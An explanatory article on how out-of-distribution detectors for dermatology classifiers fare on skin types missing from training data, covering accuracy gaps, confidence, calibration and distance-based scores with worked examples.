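# Out-of-distribution detection for unseen skin types in dermatology image classifiers

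## Why does it matter whether a classifier notices an unseen skin type?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In dermatology, the model is usually an image classifier that takes a photograph of skin and returns a likely diagnosis or a label of benign or malignant. Developers have trained most of these classifiers on pictures of light skin, so a photograph of dark skin may look unlike nearly everything in the training set. Ideally, an OOD detector would flag that photograph before anyone acts on the diagnosis.

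A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 150,000 numbers. A neural network passes them through a stack of layers, each computing weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, until a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, summarise the image. From the features the network computes one score per diagnosis, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Training adjusts the weights until the correct diagnosis tends to get the highest probability for the training images. Because the probabilities must add up to 100% across the listed diagnoses, the network cannot answer "none of the above". It still gives a diagnosis for a rash that was never on the list, or for skin of a colour absent from the training set, sometimes with a high probability.

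An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image a score that is meant to be high when the image is unlike the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system abstains or refers the patient to a clinician, which *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes as handing control to the human expert. Developers can set the threshold using in-distribution images alone, for example so that it flags 5% of them, and accept that those referrals will be unnecessary. *Enabling safe AI deployment* (Bouzon, Magesk and colleagues) notes that manufacturers now rely instead on user manuals to state an algorithm's limits, which works only if the user knows and remembers them.

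### What kind of shift is a new skin type?

Images can be OOD because of covariate shift or semantic shift. In covariate shift, the images look different but the possible diagnoses stay the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera. In semantic shift, the images show a disease that was not among the training classes, as when a classifier trained only on skin cancers is given an image of scabies. Hong and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in only P(X), the distribution of images, and semantic shift as a change in both P(X) and P(Y), the distribution of diagnoses. They include unseen patient groups among the causes of shift, giving the example of a child's chest X-ray shown to a model trained on adults.

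An unseen skin type is mainly a covariate shift, because the images change but the set of possible diagnoses stays the same. The description doesn't fit exactly, because the disease changes colour along with the surrounding skin. Erythema, the redness that marks inflammation, often looks purple, brown or grey on the darkest skin, according to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on making skin diagnosis fairer. A classifier that learned to associate eczema with pink patches loses its main cue when the patches are these colours instead.

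Disease rates differ too. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) gives a melanoma incidence of 1.0 per 100,000 among Black people and 23.5 among white people. Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *MST-AI* that melanoma on dark skin tends to appear in places the sun rarely reaches, such as the palms, the soles and under the nails. Under pure covariate shift, a given image would have the same odds of each diagnosis in both populations, which is hard to believe when incidence differs twentyfold.

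Training labels can also vary with skin type. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) compared images of the same disease and found that the odds of annotators marking erythema on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. A model trained on those annotations reproduced most of the difference on new images (an odds ratio of 0.25), even though it wasn't given the patients' skin types.

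Hong and colleagues follow the view that a shift should count as OOD only if it affects something the task depends on. An animal classifier, for example, should recognize a cow even on a beach. One could argue that a good classifier would likewise read a mole correctly on brown skin, and that flagging the patient would only deny them a service that works. The case for flagging therefore depends on whether accuracy drops on unseen skin types. To test this, researchers first need a way to identify the skin type in a photograph.

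### Skin-type scales, and who is in the training data

The standard scale in dermatology is the Fitzpatrick skin type, which dates from 1975. Its six levels run from type I, the palest skin, which always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, the darkest, which seldom or never burns. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* that the scale sorts people by their sensitivity to sunlight, and that researchers have adopted it to measure skin colour. The newer Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades that a rater compares directly with the skin.

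The individual typology angle (ITA) does without a rater. Software masks out the lesion and any hair, converts the remaining pixels to a colour space that separates lightness from hue, and computes

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is the position on an axis from blue to yellow. Take skin with L = 70 and b = 15. The ratio is 20/15 and the angle about 53°. Darker skin with L = 35 and the same b gives −15/15, or −45°. So a lower angle means darker skin. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, compute the angle for every pixel and keep the whole spread, since no one's skin is a single colour. The obvious weakness is that a dim lamp lowers L just as pigment does.

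By any of these measures, dark skin is scarce in the training data. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) used ITA to show this for two benchmark collections. The largest audit so far, *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026), pooled 29 public datasets containing 1.1 million images. Types V and VI make up 5.8% of those images but an estimated 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. The 5.8% is also an estimate, because few images came with a skin type label and a model inferred almost all of the types, but only a very large error could account for the gap. The range of diseases shown on types V and VI has also barely grown over the years, while the range on types I and II keeps widening.

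A skin type can be scarce in a dataset because it is absent or because it is rare, and the difference matters for a detector. *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024) reports no images of type V or VI in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the main public source of skin-cancer images. This is hard to verify because, as Khalkhali and colleagues note, the ISIC datasets carry no skin-colour labels. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a validation set in which both types were present but rare, with under 3% type V and a single case of type VI.

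A skin type that is absent from the training data is OOD, and a detector that compares new images with that data has at least a chance of flagging it. A rare type may or may not be flagged. Suppose type V makes up 2% of the training images and the threshold flags the most unusual 5%. All the type V images might fall in that 5%, or none of them. If none do, the detector is working correctly, because the training data included such images, but the classifier may have had far too few of them to learn what melanoma looks like on that skin.

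### How much accuracy drops

The best-known measurement comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They tested three existing algorithms on the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions that they assembled from Stanford clinics, with the lightest and darkest groups matched for diagnosis. Sensitivity, the share of cancers an algorithm called malignant, fell most for DeepDerm, a network modelled on a well-known 2017 skin-cancer classifier and trained on predominantly white patients. It caught 69% of cancers on skin types I–II (about 34 of 49) and 23% on types V–VI (about 11 of 48). ModelDerm's sensitivity fell from 41% to 12%. The third algorithm, trained on a public set of magnified skin images called HAM10000, labelled most lesions benign whatever the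 skin type, so its sensitivity is of little use for judging the effect of skin type.

Unfamiliar diseases explain some of the gap in cancer detection between light and dark skin, but apparently not all of it. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on a smaller version of the dataset, repeated the comparison on common diseases only. DeepDerm still caught 71% of cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin. ModelDerm's gap shrank to 41% against 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of DeepDerm's training images came from the same hospital as the test images, which makes the clinic or its cameras a less likely cause.

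Missing data looks like the better explanation for the gap. The same researchers retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to even out performance across groups. None closed the gap, although they had no skin-type labels and had to group images by source instead. Fine-tuning on the DDI photographs did close it.

Referral is also imperfect. Three dermatologists judging the same photographs by majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on skin types I–II and 59% on types V–VI. But 59% is still much better than the classifier's 23%, and a clinician who sees the patient in person has more than a photograph to go on.

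Those algorithms are old now. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) gives a more recent summary. It measures performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which for a cancer classifier is the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one. Random guessing gives 50%. Across six studies that reported skin tone, the pooled AUROC was 89% for types I–III and 82% for types IV–VI. This gap is much smaller than DeepDerm's, but grouping type IV with V and VI may hide a larger drop for the darkest skin types.

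Results for consumer tools are harder to interpret. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, published in January 2026, tested four apps, including ChatGPT, on 34 images per skin-type group. The apps gave the right diagnosis 25.0% of the time on types I–II and 18.4% on types V–VI. With so few images, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the apps did poorly on all skin types.

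Classifiers may also raise false alarms on some darker skin tones. When Weir and colleagues tested a current melanoma classifier on only benign lesions, its average risk scores were higher for two of the darker Monk shades, 8 and 9.

Skin type may, however, affect accuracy less than unfamiliar disease does. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four networks on DDI and found accuracy gaps of 10 to 18 points between skin-type groups. The gaps did not consistently favor lighter or darker skin, and the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin. That network's balanced accuracy (the average across classes) fell much further, from 62% to 21%, when it was moved from familiar cancers to mostly unfamiliar conditions. Kunwor and colleagues report that in an earlier Google–Stanford study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology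 condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), errors were also more closely related to the type of condition than to the patient's demographics.

The finding about disease deserves weight, but the DDI comparison is a weak test of *unseen* skin. Kunwor and colleagues froze each network and trained a small classifier on top, using 70% of the DDI patients, including dark-skinned ones, so the system had trained on every skin type before the test. The result fits fairly well with the earlier finding that fine-tuning on DDI closes the gap. The test groups were also small, at 55 to 77 images each, and subtracting the worst group's score from the best group's always gives a positive number, even if skin type makes no difference.

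A cleaner way to isolate the effect of skin colour is to change only the colour. Mohamed Akrout, a computer engineer at the University of Tennessee, describes two such tests in Fast Company Middle East's *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*. His team trained a model on light-skinned patients, then digitally darkened the skin around the lesions, and accuracy fell sharply. In another test, GPT-4 called a benign mole a melanoma when the team darkened the surrounding skin but left the mole unchanged. Digital darkening only imitates dark skin, but these tests show that a change in skin colour alone can cause a model to misclassify a lesion.

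### How good would a detector have to be?

AUROC is also the usual metric for OOD detectors. Here it is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID image, so 50% is again chance and 100% means that every OOD image outscores every ID image. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a clinic has to pick one, and a detector with a seemingly good AUROC can then catch very few of the patients it should flag.

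To see how few, assume that the scores of ID images follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that OOD scores follow the same curve moved up by some distance d. Flagging 5% of ID images puts the threshold at 1.645. The difference between one random OOD score and one random ID score is then normal too, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

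where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve lying below z. An AUROC of 57% corresponds to d ≈ 0.25. The two curves nearly coincide, the threshold sits about 1.4 standard deviations above the OOD average, and only 8% of OOD images clear it. An AUROC of 91% corresponds to d ≈ 1.9. Now the threshold lies slightly below the OOD average, and about 60% get flagged. Even 80%, which sounds decent, catches only about a third. Real scores need not be normal, so these are rough conversions.

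In a clinic that sees 1,000 patients, 50 of them with a skin type the classifier never trained on, either detector will needlessly flag about 48 of the other 950. The detector with an AUROC of 91% will also flag about 30 of the 50. The one with an AUROC of 57% will flag four, and the remaining 46 will get a diagnosis with no warning.

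## How do confidence-based scores work, and when do they miss a new skin type?

Confidence-based scores are the cheapest OOD scores, because they reuse the classifier's own outputs. The classifier's raw score for each diagnosis is called a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

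### Scores from a single run

The simplest score uses the largest of the K probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, which is what people usually mean by a classifier's confidence. Subtracting it from 1 gives an OOD score. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

It is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all the diagnoses are equally likely. Energy skips the probabilities and works from the logits:

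E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

The score treats images with higher (less negative) energy as more anomalous. The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so energy is roughly the negative of that logit.

Take a classifier with two diagnoses, malignant and benign, and four possible pairs of logits:

| Logits (malignant, benign) | Largest probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.09 | −4.02 |
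| (8, 4) | 0.98 | 0.09 | −8.02 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.97 |
| (4, 4) | 0.50 | 0.69 | −4.69 |

Suppose a familiar image has logits (8, 4) and darkening the skin lowers both by 4. The probabilities stay the same, so the first two scores don't change, while energy rises from −8.02 to −4.02. If the logits go from (4, 0) to (0.5, 0), all three scores rise. The scores can also disagree. With logits (4, 4), a two-way classifier is as uncertain as it can be, because both diagnoses are equally likely, yet the energy is lower than for (4, 0), which indicates a more familiar image.

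Entropy and maximum probability always rank images in the same order when there are two diagnoses, but they can differ when there are three. For example, probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have the same maximum as 60%, 20% and 20%, but the first set has an entropy of 0.67 and the second has 0.95.

These scores work on an existing classifier and need no OOD examples, although some versions of the energy score do need them. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Balance-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection of Skin Lesions*, retrained a network with auxiliary outliers, including brain and abdominal scans and photographs of places, then tested it on images such as colon tissue, cataracts and house numbers. A new skin type is a much subtler change than any of these.

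### Scores that need more computation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", tries to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. It first divides every logit by a temperature T, usually well above 1, which makes the probabilities more even. It then changes each pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the largest probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln p_max(x))

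Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the probability. Finally, the network runs again on x′, and the new maximum probability is the confidence. The method relies on the small change raising confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones. With two diagnoses, the temperature alone can't change how images rank by confidence. With more than two, a high temperature makes the score depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit, whereas the ordinary softmax score depends mostly on how far it is above the second-highest.

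Developers usually choose T and ε with the help of OOD images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tuned ODIN on OOD data and presented the result as an upper bound. To tune ODIN for an unseen skin type, a developer would need images of that skin type. If those images came with diagnoses, training the classifier on them might be better, since fine-tuning on diverse images closed DeepDerm's accuracy gap.

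Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image and averages the resulting probabilities. The runs differ slightly because dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, stays on after training. A deep ensemble instead averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random start.

Repeated runs can also be used to measure disagreement through mutual information, which is the entropy of the runs' average prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate runs. If two runs both give 50% malignant, the average is 50%, its entropy is 0.69, and the mutual information is 0. If one run gives 98% and the other 2%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is about 0.60. This measure is meant to isolate uncertainty that more training data could reduce.

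| Score | Computation per image | Retraining | OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy, energy | One run | No | No |
| ODIN | Two runs and one gradient calculation | No | Usually, to choose T and ε |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs, for example 5 or 100 | Only if the network has no dropout | No |
| Deep ensemble | One run per network, often 5 | Yes, several networks | No |

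Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, argue that repeated runs can be too slow for real-time triage. Their benefit is also doubtful. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared five uncertainty methods on 5,920 test images from the ISIC archive, using five runs or five networks for methods that needed more than one. The methods largely identified the same images as uncertain. The rank correlation between the entropies from dropout and the ensemble was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order.

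### Why unfamiliar images can get confident diagnoses

All these scores can detect an unfamiliar image only if it makes the classifier less confident or, over repeated runs, less consistent. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it teaches the network to separate the listed diagnoses, and a feature that reveals an unusual image may not help with that.

With two diagnoses, confidence depends only on the gap g between their logits. The probability of the first diagnosis is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), and the decision boundary is at g = 0, where each diagnosis has a probability of 50%. The last layer computes the gap as g = w·h + b, where h is the list of features and w and b are fixed after training. If a new skin type changes the features by Δh, the gap changes by w·Δh. That product can be zero even when Δh is large, and then the probabilities don't change. Confidence falls only if the gap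 moves closer to zero. If the gap moves further from zero, confidence rises and the unfamiliar image looks more typical than the familiar ones. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that rulers in skin images could raise confidence in this way.

A classifier can also be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Most image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

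The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by larger and larger numbers moves it along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between logits keep growing unless two diagnoses have the same rate. With two diagnoses, a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% confidence, a gap of 4 to 98% and a gap of 10 to 99.995%.

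If the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing, no fixed temperature T can stop softmax confidence from approaching 1, and ODIN's change to the pixels raises confidence further. Energy falls without limit if the largest logit keeps rising, but rises without limit if all the logits keep falling.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values can't go beyond black and white. So it doesn't predict what a classifier will do with dark skin. But it does show that ReLU networks don't automatically become less confident as inputs become less familiar.

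Some other designs do become less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every logit approaches zero and each of K diagnoses gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also retrained ReLU networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. This lowered confidence on noise and on some unrelated image datasets, but images of dark skin with a familiar disease are much closer to the training data than either.

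### What could darker skin do to confidence?

Darker skin could plausibly lower confidence or raise it, as two hypothetical cases show.

In the first case, the lesion stands out less. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, a mole at 35 on skin at 70 has a contrast of 35 points, while a mole at 25 on skin at 40 has a contrast of 15. Suppose the classifier's gap in favour of malignancy is proportional to contrast and was 4 on the lighter skin. On the darker skin, the gap drops to about 1.7 and confidence falls from 98% to 85%. The maximum-probability and entropy scores both rise, perhaps enough for a referral.

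A bigger change could raise confidence again. If the classifier treats very faint lesions as benign, the gap may fall past zero to −4. Confidence is then back at 98%, but in a benign diagnosis, and the patient gets no referral. So a detector might flag images of moderately dark skin and miss those of the darkest skin.

In the second case, the classifier has learned to associate dark pigment with melanoma, so dark skin around a lesion counts as evidence of malignancy. Suppose this adds 2 to the gap in every image. For a lesion already classed as malignant with a gap of 4, the gap rises to 6 and confidence rises from 98% to 99.8%. Energy doesn't help much. If the malignant logit rose, the logits are now (6, 0), with an energy of −6.00. If the benign logit fell, they are (4, −2), with an energy of −4.00. Neither energy is noticeably more anomalous than the original −4.02.

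For a lesion classed as benign, the same shift takes the gap from −4 to −2 and lowers confidence from 98% to 88%. The detector therefore becomes more likely to flag benign predictions on dark skin and less likely to flag malignant ones. Across a clinic the two effects partly cancel, so the AUROC could be close to 50% even though the shift changed every image's score. A shift of 8 would move the benign lesion's gap to +4, and the classifier would wrongly classify it as malignant with 98% confidence.

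Two results fit the second case. Weir and colleagues found higher risk scores for benign lesions on two darker Monk shades, and GPT-4 diagnosed melanoma after Akrout's team darkened the skin around a benign mole. Neither result shows what happened to the model's confidence, though, and a real classifier could show both effects.

### Confidence and calibration by skin type

Koole and colleagues' comparison is one of the few recent studies to measure uncertainty by skin type. Their test set contained at least 100 images of each Fitzpatrick type, although a 2024 paper had reported no type V or VI images in the ISIC archive. Entropy was lower on the darker types, so a detector based on entropy would probably have referred dark-skinned patients less often than light-skinned ones.

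The authors warn against reading this as good performance on dark skin, because clearly benign lesions had the lowest entropy of any category and made up almost all of the darker groups. There were only three to six malignant images for types IV and V and effectively none for type VI. That explanation is plausible, but the authors don't give entropy figures for each type, and confirming it would require a comparison restricted to benign lesions.

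Another of their findings does not depend on skin type. They judged how hard an image was for one method by counting how many of the other four misclassified it. Entropy rose with that count at first, then dipped for images that all four got wrong. Overconfidence was also highest on those images. One would expect this if different networks learn the same misleading cue. If dark pigment were such a cue, adding networks to an ensemble might not produce the disagreement that a detector relies on.

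Most other studies measure calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the diagnoses given with 80% confidence are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Take 60 predictions with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 40 with 60% for both. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

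Calibration is related to OOD detection but distinct from it. If a classifier is as accurate and as confident on a new skin type as on those it was trained on, it stays well calibrated, but a confidence-based detector won't flag the new images. The worrying case is when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, because the classifier becomes overconfident and the detector still misses the new skin type.

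There is little evidence on calibration by skin type. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the winning model from ISIC's 2020 melanoma competition on 603 lesions from a New York cancer centre. They trained helper models to predict where its risk estimates were too high or too low, then shuffled one variable at a time to see which mattered. Apart from the risk estimate itself, age mattered most, and skin type was not among the leading variables. But the set had 46 lesions on type I skin, 333 on type II, 202 on type III, 22 on type IV and none on type V or VI, so the audit could hardly have revealed a problem on dark skin.

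Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, measured uncertainty by the number of diagnoses needed to include the right one 80% of the time. Most images in a mainly white dataset needed one or two, while most in an Asian dataset needed several. This is weak evidence about the effect of skin colour, because the Asian dataset also had 12 possible diagnoses instead of eight. Neither group was unseen, because each had its own training data.

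ECE also tends to be higher for small groups, because it takes absolute values and random errors can't cancel. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy on 10 images at 80% confidence will typically differ from 80% by about 10 points, compared with about 1 point on 1,000 images. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) reported an example in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*. In their Brazilian dataset, PAD-UFES-20, light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1, and calibration looked worse on dark skin. The difference disappeared when they cut the light-skinned group to the same size. A modest real difference could still exist, since there were probably too few dark-skinned cases to reveal it.

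In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) tested OOD detection itself. They trained a classifier on four diagnoses, mostly from magnified skin images, then scored 362 DDI photographs of other diseases. The AUROC was only 50.2% for maximum probability, 51.5% for entropy and 59.9% for energy, even though the disease, the type of camera and the mix of skin tones all differed from the training data, which should have made detection fairly easy. By the rough conversion used earlier, even energy would catch only about one in ten of these photographs at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. The paper doesn't split the results by skin type, although DDI has the labels, so the effect of dark skin alone remains unknown.

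The same study shows the limits of recalibration. Shakir and colleagues used familiar images to choose a temperature for each diagnosis, which reduced the ECE on similar images from 6.1% to 3.4%. On smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, the ECE fell from 21.1% to 11.6%, still well above the uncorrected 6.1% on familiar images.

Combining confidence with a separate measure of how unusual an image is may work better than confidence alone. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) tested this on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs with skin-type labels. Adjusting the predictions for how unusual each image was improved results in every skin-type group, without using the skin-type labels. However, the data used to fit the adjustment included 555 images of types V and VI, so the experiment didn't test unseen skin types.

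## How do distance and density scores work, and when do they miss a new skin type?

Feature-based scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. They don't use the classifier's last layer, whose output can stay the same when the features change, so they can detect a change of skin colour that a confidence score misses. They can do this only if the colour changes the features by more than they already vary across the training set.

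### From a hidden layer to a distance

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Each hidden layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that show how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The usual way to turn these maps into a single list is to average each map over all its positions, as Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) do in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. A layer with 512 maps of 7 by 7 positions gives 25,088 numbers, and averaging reduces them to 512.

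If healthy skin fills 90% of the frame, it also fills about 90% of the positions averaged in each feature map. The average of a map that responds to skin colour would therefore change a lot on darker skin. But training does not particularly favour such a map unless skin colour helps with the diagnosis.

The best-known feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced as a detector for existing classifiers. For a list of features h and a diagnosis c, its square is

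d²(h, c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list of the training images with diagnosis c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies around those averages and which features vary together. The OOD score is the smallest d² over all the diagnoses, so an image counts as familiar if it is close to any one of them.

Lee and colleagues estimate one covariance matrix for all diagnoses, whereas Anthony and Kamnitsas estimate one for each. Separate matrices need more data, because a covariance matrix for 512 features can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 512 images. Rare diagnoses often have fewer. The training set in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (Mohseni, Yap and colleagues, 2021) had only 184 vascular lesions.

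The Mahalanobis score is also a simple density model. If the features of each diagnosis follow a multidimensional normal distribution, the log of the density is −d²/2 plus a constant. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that normal distributions with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But features that aren't normally distributed can also give probabilities of that form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier's features failed a standard normality test.

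Lee and colleagues' results also depended heavily on refinements. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used street-view house numbers as OOD images. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the distance score alone detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 87% for ODIN. Adding ODIN-style pixel changes and combining distances from several layers raised the distance score's detection rate to 96%. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best layer varies with the kind of shift, so a combination that works for house numbers may not work for skin colour.

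### When does a new skin tone stand out?

A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance matrix does. Suppose one feature measures skin colour and another measures lesion texture, and they vary independently. Among the training images, colour has a standard deviation of 4 and texture a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the average is then

d² = (colour shift / 4)² + (texture shift / 1)²

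A new skin tone that shifts colour by 6 units scores 36/16 = 2.25, while an unfamiliar lesion that shifts texture by only 2 units scores 4. The colour shift is three times as large but counts as less unusual because the training images already vary a lot in colour. If their standard deviation in colour were 1.5 instead of 4, the same shift would score 36/2.25 = 16.

We can turn these distances into detection rates by assuming that both features follow normal distributions. A threshold of about 6.0 then flags 5% of the training images. New images vary around their shifted average just as the training images vary around theirs, so some exceed the threshold even when that shifted average does not.

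| Shift | Standard deviation of colour in training | Squared distance of the shift | Share of shifted images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 6 units | 4 | 2.25 | 25% |
| Texture, 2 units | 4 | 4 | 42% |
| Colour, 6 units | 1.5 | 16 | 96% |

Lamps and cameras can add colour variation to the training images, as pigment does. Suppose differences between patients account for a standard deviation of 1.5, while lamps and cameras add independent variation with a standard deviation of 3.7. Because the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(1.5² + 3.7²), or about 4. The variation from lamps and cameras alone cuts the detection rate from 96% to 25%, even though the training set contains no darker patients than before. Whether a new skin tone stands out therefore depends on the total colour variation in the training images, whatever its source.

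Developers often add such variation on purpose. Mohseni and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier with colour jitter, which randomly changes each training image's colours so that the network learns not to rely on them. If the developer also computes the covariance from jittered images, the colour spread widens directly. If not, jitter may still weaken the features' response to colour. This lowers d² when unrelated variation in the same features is large compared with the remaining colour response. Without that unrelated variation, the shift and the spread would shrink by the same factor, leaving d² unchanged.

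Real feature lists also have hundreds of entries, which can make a shift harder to detect. With 512 independent features, d² averages 512 across training images, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift that adds 16 to d² would then raise the share of flagged images from 5% to only about 13%, compared with 96% in two dimensions. A new skin tone probably changes many features at once, so it could add much more than 16, but a change confined to a few features is easy to miss.

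### Neighbours, Gram matrices and kernels

The k-nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption of a normal distribution. It is the distance from the new image to the k-th closest training image:

r_k(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

In the two-dimensional example with 1,000 training images and k = 10, an image shifted by 6 units in colour scores about 0.5, and one shifted by 2 units in texture scores about 0.7. As before, the colour shift scores lower because varied lighting puts training images close to the new skin tone. With the narrower colour spread, the colour shift scores about 2.7.

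The k-nearest-neighbour score handles rare skin types differently from the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training images show type V skin and form a tight cluster away from the rest. With k = 10, a new type V image looks familiar because its 10th neighbour is inside the cluster. With k = 50, at least 30 of its neighbours must come from other skin types, so the same image may be flagged. The choice of k therefore determines how many training images a skin type needs to look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a benchmark with 10 classes and k = 200 for one with 100.

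They also divide each feature vector by its length before measuring distances, and report that this is important for good results. This removes any change that scales every feature by the same factor, so if darker skin mainly weakened all the features equally, the detector would miss it. On CIFAR-10, their score had an average AUROC of 94.6% over five OOD datasets, compared with 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, which still did better on two of the five.

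Zaid, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images*, adapt the neighbour approach to skin lesions. They count a training image as a neighbour of a new image only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. They also retrain the network using artificial OOD images, made by covering the lesion in a training photograph with healthy skin from the same photograph. The network learns to place these far from the originals. Both versions have the same skin colour, so the network can't use it to tell them apart. This training should make the features more sensitive to what is wrong with a lesion, but gives no reason to expect them to be more sensitive to an unseen skin tone.

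Gram-matrix scores look at which patterns occur together. Let F be a table with one row per feature map and one column per position. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, a 2021 paper with that title, gives the matrix of order p as

G = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the detector computes each entry by multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products, so the entry is large when both patterns are strong in the same places. For each diagnosis, the detector stores the smallest and largest value each entry took in training. It scores a new image by adding up, across all layers, how far the image's entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted diagnosis.

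If an entry ranged from 20 to 80 in training, a new value of 75 adds nothing to the score, while a value of 100 exceeds the maximum by a quarter. But minimum and maximum values are unusually sensitive to stray images. A single training photograph with a value of 100, perhaps taken in a dim room, would have widened the range so that the new value also added nothing. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), which introduced the score, reports that these ranges work very well for images far from the training data but poorly for finer distinctions. Mohseni and colleagues cite a similar result for skin images, where OOD images from closer domains were much harder to detect.

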